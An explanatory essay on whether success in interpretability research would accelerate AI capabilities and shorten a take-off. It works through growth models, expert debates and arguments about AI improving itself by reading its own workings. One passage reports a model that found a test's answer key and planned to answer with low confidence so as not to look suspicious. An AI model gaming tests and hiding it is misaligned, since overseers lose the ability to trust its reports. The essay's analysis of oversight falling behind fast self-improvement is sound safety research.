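# Would success in AI transparency speed up AI enough to make a fast take-off harder to manage?

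## The question and the ideas it rests on

Transparency is the degree to which people understand an AI model's internal workings, and interpretability is the research field that tries to increase it. Much of this work is for safety, because people who understand how a model produces its behaviour are more likely to find a fault before it does harm. But the same understanding might help engineers build stronger models. Some safety researchers therefore worry that success would speed up AI progress, and that this could happen at a bad time, when AI systems have begun to do AI research themselves and progress is already fast.

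### How a network learns, and why its makers cannot read it

Modern AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula built from simple units called neurons, which sit in layers. In a common design each neuron takes the numbers coming out of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

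output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The weights usually start out random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, and measures how wrong the output is. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with more examples an enormous number of times. *Transparency and AGI safety* (2021) compares this to a ball rolling down a hilly landscape into a nearby valley. The training data determine the shape of the hills, and the starting weights determine where the ball starts.

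People choose the layout of the network, the data and the training procedure, but nobody chooses the weights. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". He contrasts them with ordinary software such as a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. The part of a language model that summarises a financial document wasn't written by a programmer, and it is somewhere in billions of unlabelled numbers.

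Olah started one of the first systematic attempts to interpret neural networks. His slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, divide the work into two steps, which he calls "not at all easy": understand correctly what every neuron responds to, then understand the weights that connect them. The neurons come first because a weight of 0.3 between two neurons can't be interpreted without knowing what they detect.

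### Features and circuits

Researchers hope to find features at the first step. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, such as a curved edge or a floppy ear. Either a single neuron or a combination of neurons can carry it. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a small circuit in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One neuron about midway through the network responds to cars. Its inputs include features from the previous layer that respond to car windows and to wheels. The weights vary by position, so windows excite the neuron when they are in the upper part of the image patch it covers, and wheels excite it when they are in the lower part. A person can read this rule from the weights and test it, because anyone who understands a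 circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

The next layer of the same network shows why this is usually much harder. There, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate neuron for cars. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. It lets a network store more features than it has neurons, and it works as long as the features sharing a neuron rarely turn up together. The extra features fit because a space of n dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, though only n that are exactly so. Superposition makes the weights hard for a person to interpret. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

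Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. The main tool against it has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a model's internal activity into separate features. Amodei reports that Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, and he thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. Anthropic's researchers have also traced circuits in language models. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin.

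### What would count as strong transparency

The worry is about strong transparency, which means understanding a model so faithfully and completely that people could use that understanding to predict, rebuild or redesign what the model computes. A catalogue of features or a few hand-traced circuits falls well short of this. There are two concrete ways to measure strong transparency.

Olah imagines success in transparency as reverse compilation. A compiler turns source code that people can follow into machine instructions that hardly anyone can, and reverse compilation would turn a trained network back into readable code. Evan Hubinger (2019) reports in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that this code might be gigantic, perhaps as large as the core of the Linux operating system, but it would be faithful to the model and people could understand it. Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's at OpenAI,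 defined "faithful" in a comment under Hubinger's post as meaning that the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no effect on its final accuracy. Goh would allow rounding the weights or deleting ones that make no difference to accuracy, but he would not accept a simplified sketch of roughly what the network does.

The other yardstick comes from Lucius Bushnaq, one of several researchers whose opinions Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) collected in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Bushnaq thinks that aligning a model properly and detecting deception in it would take about as much understanding as writing by hand, in the programming language C, a language model roughly as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The programmer could not use numerical optimisation, the automatic adjustment of weights described above, and so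 would have to know how to put in everything that GPT-2 learned from its training text about grammar, facts and style.

The two tests overlap but differ. Someone who had decompiled GPT-2 could pass Bushnaq's test on a technicality by copying out the code. Passing it in spirit requires knowing why the code works and being able to write it without copying, and a person who can do that can probably also see what to change. Bushnaq's test is therefore more relevant to capability, meaning what a model can do, apart from whether it does what people want. He expected that level of insight to carry a high risk of "massive capability improvements", because existing designs had come mostly from guesswork and he saw little sign that they were near the limit of what the hardware and data allow.

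One tiny case comes close to both. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out how InceptionV1 detects curves and then built an artificial version by setting the weights by hand. A curve detector responds to short pieces of curve, found by an earlier layer, that lie end to end along the right arc. Pieces running in the opposing orientation inhibit it. The handmade neurons responded approximately as the learned ones do across a range of radii and orientations. An approximate match would not satisfy Goh's definition, and this is one family of neurons in the early part of a vision network, but it is evidence that the idea has some substance.

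More ambitious forms of transparency were far off when the people quoted here wrote about them. *Transparency and AGI safety* describes exact transparency as an aspiration that the field was nowhere near achieving, and Bushnaq said in 2023 that researchers had barely begun to understand the insides of networks. Amodei was more hopeful two years later, and said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He meant a scan that diagnoses most problems in a model. A doctor can read a brain scan without being able to build a brain, so it seems quite possible that transparency will become useful for safety well before it meets either standard.

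### Take-off, and what makes one hard to manage

A take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast take-off lasts months or less. The usual reason for expecting one is that AI could do AI research. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (2023), Tom Davidson guessed that software progress (everything except more computing power, such as better algorithms and data) had driven about half of AI progress over the preceding five years. He argued that software progress might speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, once AI could fully automate AI research, though bottlenecks such as diminishing returns might prevent this.

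The speed of a take-off differs from its smoothness. A take-off could be fast and still pass through every intermediate level of ability, or it could include an abrupt jump after years of slow change. The worry about transparency involves both, because a single large discovery would be a jump and might also speed up later progress.

A faster take-off would be harder to manage in three ways. First, there would be less time to react. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that safety and governance efforts must keep pace with what AI can do, and that one reason to prefer a slow take-off is that a fast one leaves society too little time. Suppose a government needs three months to examine a new model and decide how to respond. At Davidson's tenfold pace, software would advance in those three months as much as it used to in two and a half years, so the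 decision would concern a model long out of date. Second, there would be fewer warnings. When progress is slow, weaker systems fail in ways that people can see and survive, and people have time to learn from a failure before a stronger system repeats it. Third, oversight would tend to fall behind capability, because methods for checking one generation of models may not work on the next, and researchers would have less time to develop and test replacements.

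### Where the worry comes from

Hubinger's 2019 post first brought these ideas together in a form that people still debate. He wrote it after long conversations with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Olah confirmed in the comments that the post described his views pretty accurately. Most of it explains how transparency could make AI safer. Near the end, Hubinger asks whether transparency work also speeds up capabilities and answers, "Yes, it probably does". Olah agreed that this was a drawback but was willing to bet that the benefits outweigh it, mainly because he hoped the field would move to deliberate design, which means improving models by understanding why they work instead of by trial and error.

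The post contains little about how fast a take-off might be, but the subject came up in the comments. Raemon suggested there that some understanding might be more dangerous than none, if it were enough to build general intelligence but not enough to make it reliable. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the first effect of understanding AI better is that people build systems that do what they want, and that one should distrust arguments that need several more steps to reach the opposite conclusion. He added that he would trust this reasoning much less if take-off were discontinuous, so the disagreement about transparency was partly about take-off from the beginning.

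### Five claims

Shah's complaint about extra steps is fair, and the best response is to list them. The strong form of the worry that success in transparency would make a fast take-off harder to manage requires all of the following to be true.

1. Researchers reach strong transparency, and do so for advanced models. The evidence here is measurement of how legible models are and how that changes as they improve. Olah's guess in 2019 was that a model's concepts get crisper up to about human level and more alien after that, which would put the best chance of success close to the start of a take-off. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post a year later, pointed out that clear concepts may still be hard to recover: human concepts are easy for humans, yet neuroscientists struggle to find them in the wiring of a brain.

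2. Strong transparency makes models more capable. Arguments about how engineers would use the knowledge bear on this, and so do past cases in which a finding about one model's insides shaped the design of a later model. Experiments that raise a model's performance by reading or changing its internal activity are more direct evidence, provided they add an ability and do not merely bring out one the model already had.

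3. The gains are large and sudden. Experiments give some idea of size, and growth models show what a gain of a given size would do to the pace of progress. A modest past record settles less than one might think. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few findings to have most of the impact, and suggest that a breakthrough on superposition might, for instance, cut the computing cost of today's standard language-model design by a factor of ten.

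4. The gains come when AI is doing much of AI research. What counts here is observation of AI companies: how much of the research their models do, and where their improvements come from.

5. The help that transparency gives to oversight does not make up for the lost time. Tests of whether people can find hidden faults with interpretability tools are the relevant evidence. In Olah's "auditing game", one researcher secretly alters a network, say so that it labels any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another has to find the change without looking at the network's mistakes.

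The chance that all five hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Putting each step at 70 per cent gives about 17 per cent for the whole, and putting each at 50 per cent gives about 3 per cent. These figures only illustrate how quickly the probability falls as plausible claims are chained together, and they can mislead in either direction. Weaker transparency might already produce some gains, so the worry could come partly true even if nobody writes GPT-2 by hand. On the other hand, Hobbhahn and Chan think interpretability's usefulness for capability probably rises in proportion to its usefulness for safety. If they are right, the discoveries that make large gains more likely also make it harder to argue that better oversight fails to compensate.

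## Arguments that understanding a model would make it more capable

The second of the five claims is that strong transparency would make models more capable, just as engineers usually improve a machine by learning how it works. AI has been an exception so far. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a review of research that tries to reverse-engineer networks, points out that developers have not needed to understand the mechanisms inside their models to make them capable. Anyone who holds the second claim has to explain why understanding would matter more in the future than it has so far.

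### Three routes from understanding to capability

Hobbhahn and Chan start from the premise that understanding a system makes it easier to improve, and describe three ways interpretability research could lead to more capable models.

The most obvious argument is that studying a network could directly reveal ways to improve it. A researcher might notice that it does something wastefully, and an engineer could then remove the waste so that the next model does more with the same computing power. In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, the pseudonymous writer plex (2024) suspects that interpretability appeals to AI companies partly because it would show them where their models' internals are inefficient. But in April 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. The closest example they could give was a design that became easier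 to interpret with almost no loss in performance.

Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, cite Chinchilla as a success. DeepMind found a new rule for how a language model's size should grow with available computing power, and used it to train a model that outperformed its competitors. But DeepMind found the rule by comparing training runs, without examining any features or circuits. The case supports the view, which hardly anyone disputes, that understanding how training behaves helps developers build more capable models, but it is not evidence that understanding a model's internals does.

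Interpretability can also motivate other people's new ideas. Hobbhahn and Chan cited two cases, the architectures H3 and Hyena, whose designers confirmed that Anthropic's work on one kind of circuit was a core motivation. However, the designers might have developed these architectures without that work. Apart from these two cases, Hobbhahn and Chan thought that interpreting particular networks had led to very few gains that would not have happened otherwise.

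The remaining route is through tools that could speed up engineering even without any deep discovery about intelligence. Suppose an engineer wants a model to have some property and keeps adjusting the training until it does. Each round of adjustment would be shorter if the engineer could check directly whether the network has learned the relevant concept, or see which circuit produces the behaviour.

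Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) develops this idea furthest. Its author, Thomas McGrath, works for Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the answer. McGrath complains that developers train a model, test it, change something and train again. He wants to let them steer while training is going on. In his example, a model trains on texts that do basic arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. It gets better at arithmetic and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. Each text demands a small correction to the network's internal activity, and a sparse autoencoder can divide that correction among features:

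score of a feature = average over the text of (activity of the feature × overlap between the feature's direction and the correction)

The scores show the arithmetic and the pirate talk separately, along with accidental changes such as starting more sentences with "So". An engineer could then keep the arithmetic and discard the rest. Deleting the pirate part of the correction doesn't work, because the network learns to represent the same thing another way, but McGrath reports that other algorithms work for fairly simple behaviours. He expects capability to improve because an expert's written comment contains far more information than the single score used in ordinary training. If interpretability could turn such comments into targeted changes, a model would learn from fewer examples.

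McGrath concedes that one could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as by using pairs of texts that differ only in style. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) argues more generally that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. When Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed the post, he still thought this was basically right. He could not name a technique based on reverse-engineering that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task, unless the task was interpretability itself. Goodfire has since reported using interpretability to cut a language model's hallucinations in half, which would be a counterexample if ordinary training could not have done as well for the same effort. Of the three routes, tools look the most likely to produce gains soon, because they need the least understanding, but also the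 least likely to produce a sudden jump.

### Does knowledge for safety double as knowledge for capability?

The case for a larger effect rests on a claim about knowledge itself. Lucius Bushnaq, who proposed the test of writing GPT-2 by hand, put it as follows in the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*:

1. To align a model properly, people must understand how it does what it does.
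2. People who understand that can also see how to build a better one.
3. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which insights will help only with the first task.
4. So usefulness for safety and usefulness for capability rise roughly in proportion.

He says "it's all one tech tree", a term from strategy games, where each invention opens up later ones. He compares this to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. He also thinks that aiming a powerful AI is harder than building one, so anyone who learned how to aim one would already have learned most of how to build one.

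Others close to the work agree at least in part. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda expects real understanding to be valuable for both safety and capability "in a way that's pretty correlated". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to overall progress in AI. His examples are that training on human feedback, an alignment method, also made early AI assistants work, and that companies can monitor a model's written reasoning only because they learned to build models that reason in writing. Safety and capability advanced together in both cases, but neither advance came from looking inside a network, so the examples support Bushnaq's general picture better than his premises about transparency.

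The first premise is the most open to attack, because recent tools can show what a model is thinking without showing how it thinks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes activation verbalizers, which are AI models trained to read another model's internal activity and describe it in plain English. Anthropic used one on a model that had accidentally found the answer key to a test. According to the verbalizer, the model would give the right answer with low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious. This is useful for oversight, but the verbalizer is also a black box, and its output doesn't contain the algorithm the other model used to reach its decision. An engineer would learn little from it about designing a better model.

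Bushnaq replies that interpretability tools that fall far short of letting people reimplement a system by hand are quite safe to develop, but don't help much with alignment either. The disagreement is therefore about how much understanding safety requires. If reading a model's thoughts is enough, as Amodei's comparison with a medical scan implies, interpretability can improve safety a good deal before it improves capability at all. If safety requires knowing why the thoughts arise, Bushnaq is probably right. Mckernon and Shovelain add a distinction that applies even to deep understanding. They think working out an AI's values is much safer than working out how it plans, because people could use knowledge of how it plans to improve its planning.

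Even if interpretability's benefits to safety and capabilities are proportional, one could be ten times the other. Nanda accepts that the two are correlated but still thinks interpretability is far better on balance than most capability research.

A stronger argument concerns timing. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares (2023) supports the field and guessed that it was not close to insights that would significantly improve models. But he argued that if it succeeds well enough to change the outlook for AI risk, it will "start stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us". He doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that an engineer may find a correctable flaw, and so improve a model, after understanding only a small part of the network, while ruling out hidden bad behaviour requires confidence about all the parts that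 matter. Partial understanding comes before complete understanding, so developers would be able to improve models before they could rule out hidden bad behaviour.

The best reply is that partial understanding could help people find a model's hidden motives before it helps engineers improve the model, the reverse of the order Soares expects. Engineers already have a powerful method, trial and error on a huge scale, and a small insight makes no difference unless it beats that. People looking for hidden motives have much weaker alternatives, so a tool that catches one kind of deception is useful at once. Soares also doesn't discuss what his own order implies about the pace of progress. If useful insights turn up all along the way to full understanding, the gains will tend to arrive gradually, which is easier to manage than a jump.

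### What a quiet record proves

A jump in capabilities could still come if, as Hobbhahn and Chan expect, a few findings have most of the impact. Their example is the paper that introduced the transformer, the standard design for language models. They conclude that someone who publishes five minor results without harm should not assume that a major one will also be harmless.

If a hundred interpretability findings have produced no large gain in capability, that is decent evidence that such gains are uncommon, but it does little to show that they never happen. Suppose each finding independently has a 1 per cent chance of producing a large gain. The chance that a hundred findings produce none is then 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the chance per finding were 5 per cent, it would be only about 0.6 per cent. Later findings may also differ from earlier ones. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that interpretability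 has so far been too far behind the best models to be useful to their builders, which could change if it catches up.

This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, it applies to any basic research on AI. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan collected, says that worries about basic insights "do not seem unique to interpretability". A case against transparency in particular needs a reason to think its large findings are more common or larger than those of other fields. Second, the benefits have a heavy tail too, as Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge, so future work may help safety far more than past work has.

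The type of breakthrough also matters. In a footnote to their superposition example, Hobbhahn and Chan say that a sparse coding scheme, which separates features without explaining the network that uses them, is less likely to advance capability than a fundamental insight into transformers. Sparse autoencoders are such a scheme. Charbel-Raphaël warned in 2023 that useful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish. In his later review he says this was probably wrong, because tools like sparse autoencoders would not boost capability much even if they became useful. But he also says he would not be that surprised if interpretability led to a completely new way of building AI that needs much less data. The heavy-tail argument likewise supports a small chance of a large effect, and nobody can estimate that chance well from the record.

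### Why understanding might add little

The standard objection to these arguments is that AI researchers have repeatedly succeeded without trying to understand. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He explains that computing keeps getting cheaper, but researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. They build in human knowledge, which helps for a while, and then a simpler method with far more computing overtakes them. Sutton adds that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", so people should build in only the methods that discover those contents.

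Applied to transparency, the argument is that interpretability uncovers what networks have learned, but building that knowledge into a network works less well than having the network learn it with more computing power, so the knowledge won't produce the strongest models. Pachocki's account of OpenAI's history fits this argument. He regards new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling" and says that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go along with access to computing power.

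How much this settles depends on how one reads Sutton. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes a hard reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a soft one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. Only the hard reading would make understanding useless, and it fits poorly with what AI companies do. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who transcribed Anthropic's presentation to investors, quotes the company's co-founder Tom Brown on "compute multipliers". With a fourfold multiplier, a developer can use 25 units of computing to train a model that used to take 100, or use 100 to train one that would have taken 400. Brown adds that multipliers build on one another. Better algorithms of this kind complement scale by making every unit of computing more productive.

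The bitter lesson is a strong objection to reading the grammar and facts out of a language model and writing them into a program by hand, which is what Sutton warns against. It is a weak objection to studying the model to learn why most of the effort in training is wasted and then fixing the training method, because that improves a general method. McGrath defends Goodfire's programme on these grounds, saying that the company has no interest in hard-wiring human ideas into networks and that it puts more computation into the training step itself. This answers the objection in principle, but leaves open whether anyone has learned something about training from a network's insides that experiments alone would not have shown.

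Casper raises a different doubt, that most known ways of making a network more interpretable, such as forcing it to keep its concepts separate or passing its information through a narrow channel, tend to harm its performance. He allows for exceptions, including some architectures and tools for editing models. This suggests that transparency would slow capability down, but the argument concerns models built to be interpretable. The worry about take-off is mostly about understanding models built for performance, and studying such a model doesn't make it any worse.

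The last objection is that far fewer people work on interpretability than directly on capability, so even if interpretability research helps a little, it can only be a small part of the total. One participant in the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post expected less than a proportional share, because getting better performance out of training is hard, many people are trying, and work with other aims will rarely achieve it by accident. A second participant answered that the physicists who studied nuclear fission were not working on weapons either. The second also expected a survey of top machine-learning engineers to place several of Olah's articles among the ten most useful things to read. The first offered to bet at even odds that none would appear, expecting the list to consist of advice on debugging and software libraries. The second then asked for odds of two to one.

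Headcount is good evidence about interpretability's average effect but weak evidence about its largest possible effect. It also counts the wrong people, because the effect of a public finding depends on how many engineers could use it. If capability researchers greatly outnumber safety researchers, as Mckernon and Shovelain suspect, a useful finding would spread quickly. In a comment on Soares's post, a defender of open research imagined interpretability becoming a set of standard software tools that everyone uses, and supposed that after five years capability would be six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Progress would then be about 10 per cent faster. This is only an illustration of the sort of gain that many small contributions might add up to.

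### Olah's conditional

Olah argues that the same change in how AI is designed could both speed up capabilities and help alignment. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that the main question is whether deliberate design based on interpretability can beat automated approaches. In 2019 the leading automated approach was neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network layouts and keeps those that perform best. If deliberate design works better, capabilities improve faster, but the field also shifts towards people understanding what they build, which Olah expects to help alignment significantly. If automated search works better, interpretability causes neither change but is still useful for auditing.

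The appeal of this is easiest to see in symbols. Let p be the chance that deliberate design wins, A the harm from acceleration, S the benefit of the shift, and B the benefit of auditing, which arrives either way. The expected value of the research is then

B + p(S − A)

If S is larger than A, the result is positive whatever p is, so nobody has to forecast whether deliberate design will win. Olah thinks S is large partly for cultural reasons. In his analogy, people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may see no problem with a bigger pile, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when nobody has done the analysis.

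The argument depends on there being only two outcomes, but understanding might also speed up the automated search without replacing it. Engineers could learn from an interpretability result that half of the designs on their list are hopeless, then try the other half by the usual trial and error. Capability would advance faster without changing how the field works. Similarly, Hobbhahn and Chan expect that even if a design starts out understandable, others would quickly combine or modify it by trial and error in ways that make it less interpretable. James Payor commented on their post that someone can assemble a powerful AI out of parts that people understand and still not understand the whole.

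If q is the chance of this mixed outcome, the expected value becomes B + p(S − A) − qA. If S is twice A, then leaving auditing aside, the research does net harm whenever q is larger than p, so the conclusion depends on a forecast of p and q after all. It also depends on timing, because one discovery can produce A, while S requires a whole profession to change how it works, which probably takes years. In a take-off lasting months, most of S might come too late.

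AI agents have since taken over part of the search, and they are far better at it than the programs of 2019 were. OpenAI said that its number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It also said that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that agents needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours. There are two opposing arguments about how this affects understanding.

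Understanding a model could become unnecessary. It helps engineers by reducing the number of experiments they need to run, but agents can run experiments with little human labour. If an agent can test a thousand variations overnight, there is less need to understand why one of them works.

But even with agents, experiments still require computing power. A commenter on Soares's post relays an argument from a conversation with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and others. The argument is that most advances have come from tinkering, which gets more expensive as models grow, so researchers may begin to look elsewhere for ideas, and interpretability is an obvious place. Agents strengthen this argument because, if they can generate more ideas than anyone has the computing power to test, knowing which ones to skip becomes more valuable. They could also do much of the tedious interpretability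 work that has held people back, such as inspecting features one at a time.

The second argument seems stronger for large, expensive models and the first for anything an agent can test cheaply, so agents will probably use some understanding to narrow a search that is still mostly search. That is the mixed outcome, and it is the one that Olah's argument leaves out. Agents also make a further outcome possible:

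| Outcome | Effect on capability | Effect on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People design deliberately | Faster | Designers know why their models work |
| Automated search wins outright | No change from transparency | Auditing only |
| Understanding narrows the search | Faster | Auditing, with little change in habits |
| Agents design deliberately and people can't follow | Faster | Depends on whether people can trust the agents' explanations |

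Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalization, which is how a model behaves in situations unlike its training. He thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If AI systems do produce such a theory, they may be able to use it before people have checked it.

### Could an AI improve itself by reading its own workings?

Everything above assumes that somebody uses the understanding to train another model, which takes time and a great deal of computing. A separate argument removes that step. A LessWrong user called RicG set it out in *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023), soon after OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2. The argument goes like this:

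1. A sufficiently capable AI could work out the algorithms that its own network carries out.
2. It could write some of them down as ordinary code and replace the corresponding parts of the network.
3. It could reason about code far more easily than about billions of weights.
4. The code would run efficiently enough on existing hardware to compete with the network.
5. Each improvement would help it find further ones, well beyond what ordinary training can reach.
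6. So it could improve itself very fast, without waiting for expensive training runs.

For take-off this would matter more than any of the earlier arguments, because the time and cost of training are among the main things that would slow an AI down. RicG's evidence for the second step is a small network that researchers had trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. They reverse-engineered it and found that it used a strange, roundabout method. A programmer who knew what the network was doing could replace it with a few lines of faster, more exact code. RicG also gives a reason to expect similar waste elsewhere, which is that training proceeds by small steps and so may miss algorithms that a designer could find. Evolution, for example, never gave animals steel bones, because there is no series of small, useful steps from bone to steel.

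The fourth step is the weakest, as RicG acknowledges, because graphics chips are already very good at the multiplications that networks use. A commenter who had worked with neural networks for a couple of decades argued that arithmetic is a special case, because people know exactly what the right procedure is, and that planning is more typical. The core of planning may be a short program that searches through possible moves, but the search works well only with good estimates of which moves are promising. Those estimates depend on a vast number of loose associations, and a network may be close to the most compact way of storing them. The commenter added that code is worse than a network at continuing to learn. RicG replied that nobody had shown better algorithms to be impossible. That is true, but one example from arithmetic is weak evidence that they exist for most kinds of thinking.

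Another commenter doubted the first step, because a network that packs many features into few neurons would seem to need a larger network to describe it, which would need a still larger one. RicG answered that a model could study itself piece by piece, as human researchers do with circuits. This seems right, since the argument doesn't require the model to hold a complete description of itself at one time.

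In a milder and more plausible version, an AI could use interpretability tools to look for waste in a network like its own and then propose a better way to train its successor, without turning itself into code. Mckernon and Shovelain describe something close to this when they warn that a model able to explain its own neurons and write code might improve itself rapidly. They consider AI that interprets AI much riskier than people who do. But the milder version still requires a training run, so it amounts to the tools route with an AI doing the engineer's work. Brown expects Claude, Anthropic's model, to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself, but this doesn't depend on interpretability, since an agent can also find them by experiment.

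Models already interpret themselves in a limited way. Astral Codex Ten notes that the easiest way to make an activation verbalizer is to use the same model as both reader and subject. This describes what the model is thinking about, but RicG's argument needs the algorithm behind the thought, and *The Story So Far* is clear that a verbalizer can't explain what it knows. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the goal of fully understanding networks is still alive, though some in the field have turned to more pragmatic aims. Even on RicG's timeline, an AI would have to be better than people in most domains before it could do this research on itself, and might then need a couple of years to finish. If self-analysis ever works as RicG describes, it would therefore speed up a take-off that had already begun.

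## How a capability gain would change the speed of take-off

The third of the five claims is that transparency's gains would be large and sudden. How much a gain would shorten a take-off depends on its size, on whether AI systems are already doing AI research when it arrives, and on whether it speeds up later research or only improves existing models. Forecasters use a growth model from economics to make rough estimates for each case.

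### When AI improves AI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, introduces the model with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers then running need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing because each doubling takes longer than the last.

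But suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on. The total never exceeds 8 months, however many doublings there are. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so progress would slow at some point, but nobody knows how far above the first automated researchers that point is.

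The general version uses research effort R and software efficiency S, which is how much capability a given amount of computing power yields.

growth rate of S = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and it is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and k is a constant. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S means that the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S and the formula becomes

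growth rate of S = c · S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Forecasters usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. They can estimate r while humans still do the research, because when efficiency grows steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

### A gain before AI does the research

If people still do the research and software efficiency triples every year, a one-time doubling of efficiency would bring log 2 / log 3 of a year, or about 7.6 months, of progress at once. A tenfold gain, the size that Hobbhahn and Chan imagined from a breakthrough on superposition, would bring about 2.1 years of progress at once.

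Tripling each year is at the low end of the published estimates. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, an institute that researches trends in AI, collects several estimates for language models, with central values from 3 to 20 times a year. It gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The range is wide because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used, and because the statistical methods rely on assumptions, such as that every company has equally good software at a given date. A discovery saves less time the faster AI is already improving. At 10 times a year, a one-time doubling saves only 3.6 months, and a tenfold gain saves one year.

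The lead would probably also shrink. In the growth model, ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises, whatever caused the rise, so after a jump the same number of engineers face a harder problem. If β is 0.5 and efficiency would otherwise triple each year, then a year and a half after a one-time doubling, software would be only about 1.4 times as efficient as it would have been without the doubling. Roughly the same thing happens when a discovery brings forward improvements that others would have made anyway.

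In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expects software efficiency to rise between a thousandfold and a hundred-millionfold by 2035 at current rates of growth in computing power and algorithms. A sudden tenfold gain would be dramatic at the time, but it would equal only one of the three to eight tenfold gains that METR already expects.

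### The same gain inside the loop

A second illustration starts after AI has taken over the research. Let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.5, so that r is 1.2 and progress accelerates mildly. The formula then sends S to infinity at a definite date. No real system would get there, but the time left until this blow-up is a convenient measure of how long the take-off lasts:

time to blow-up = 1 / ((λ − β) · c · S^(λ−β))

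Doubling S divides this time by 2^0.1, which is about 1.07. Doubling c, the productivity of research itself, divides it by 2.

| Gain | Cut in the time to blow-up |
|---|---|
| One-time doubling of efficiency | 7% |
| One-time tenfold gain | 21% |
| Rate gain of 10% | 9% |
| Rate gain of 100% (c doubles) | 50% |

A one-time gain does so little here because it saves only the time that ordinary research would have needed to make the same improvement, and inside the loop that research is fast. If the first doubling would have taken a month, the whole process lasts about 15 months, and getting that doubling at the start saves one month. A tenfold gain saves about three. That could still hurt a government that needed those months to examine a model, but the remaining 12 would go as they would have without the gain.

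A gain in the rate of progress speeds up all later research. One defender of open research imagined interpretability speeding up progress by about 10 per cent. Inside the loop, that shortens the take-off more than a one-time doubling of efficiency does. Before the loop, the doubling has the larger effect, because research that is 10 per cent faster needs more than six years to build up the 7.6-month lead that the doubling gives immediately.

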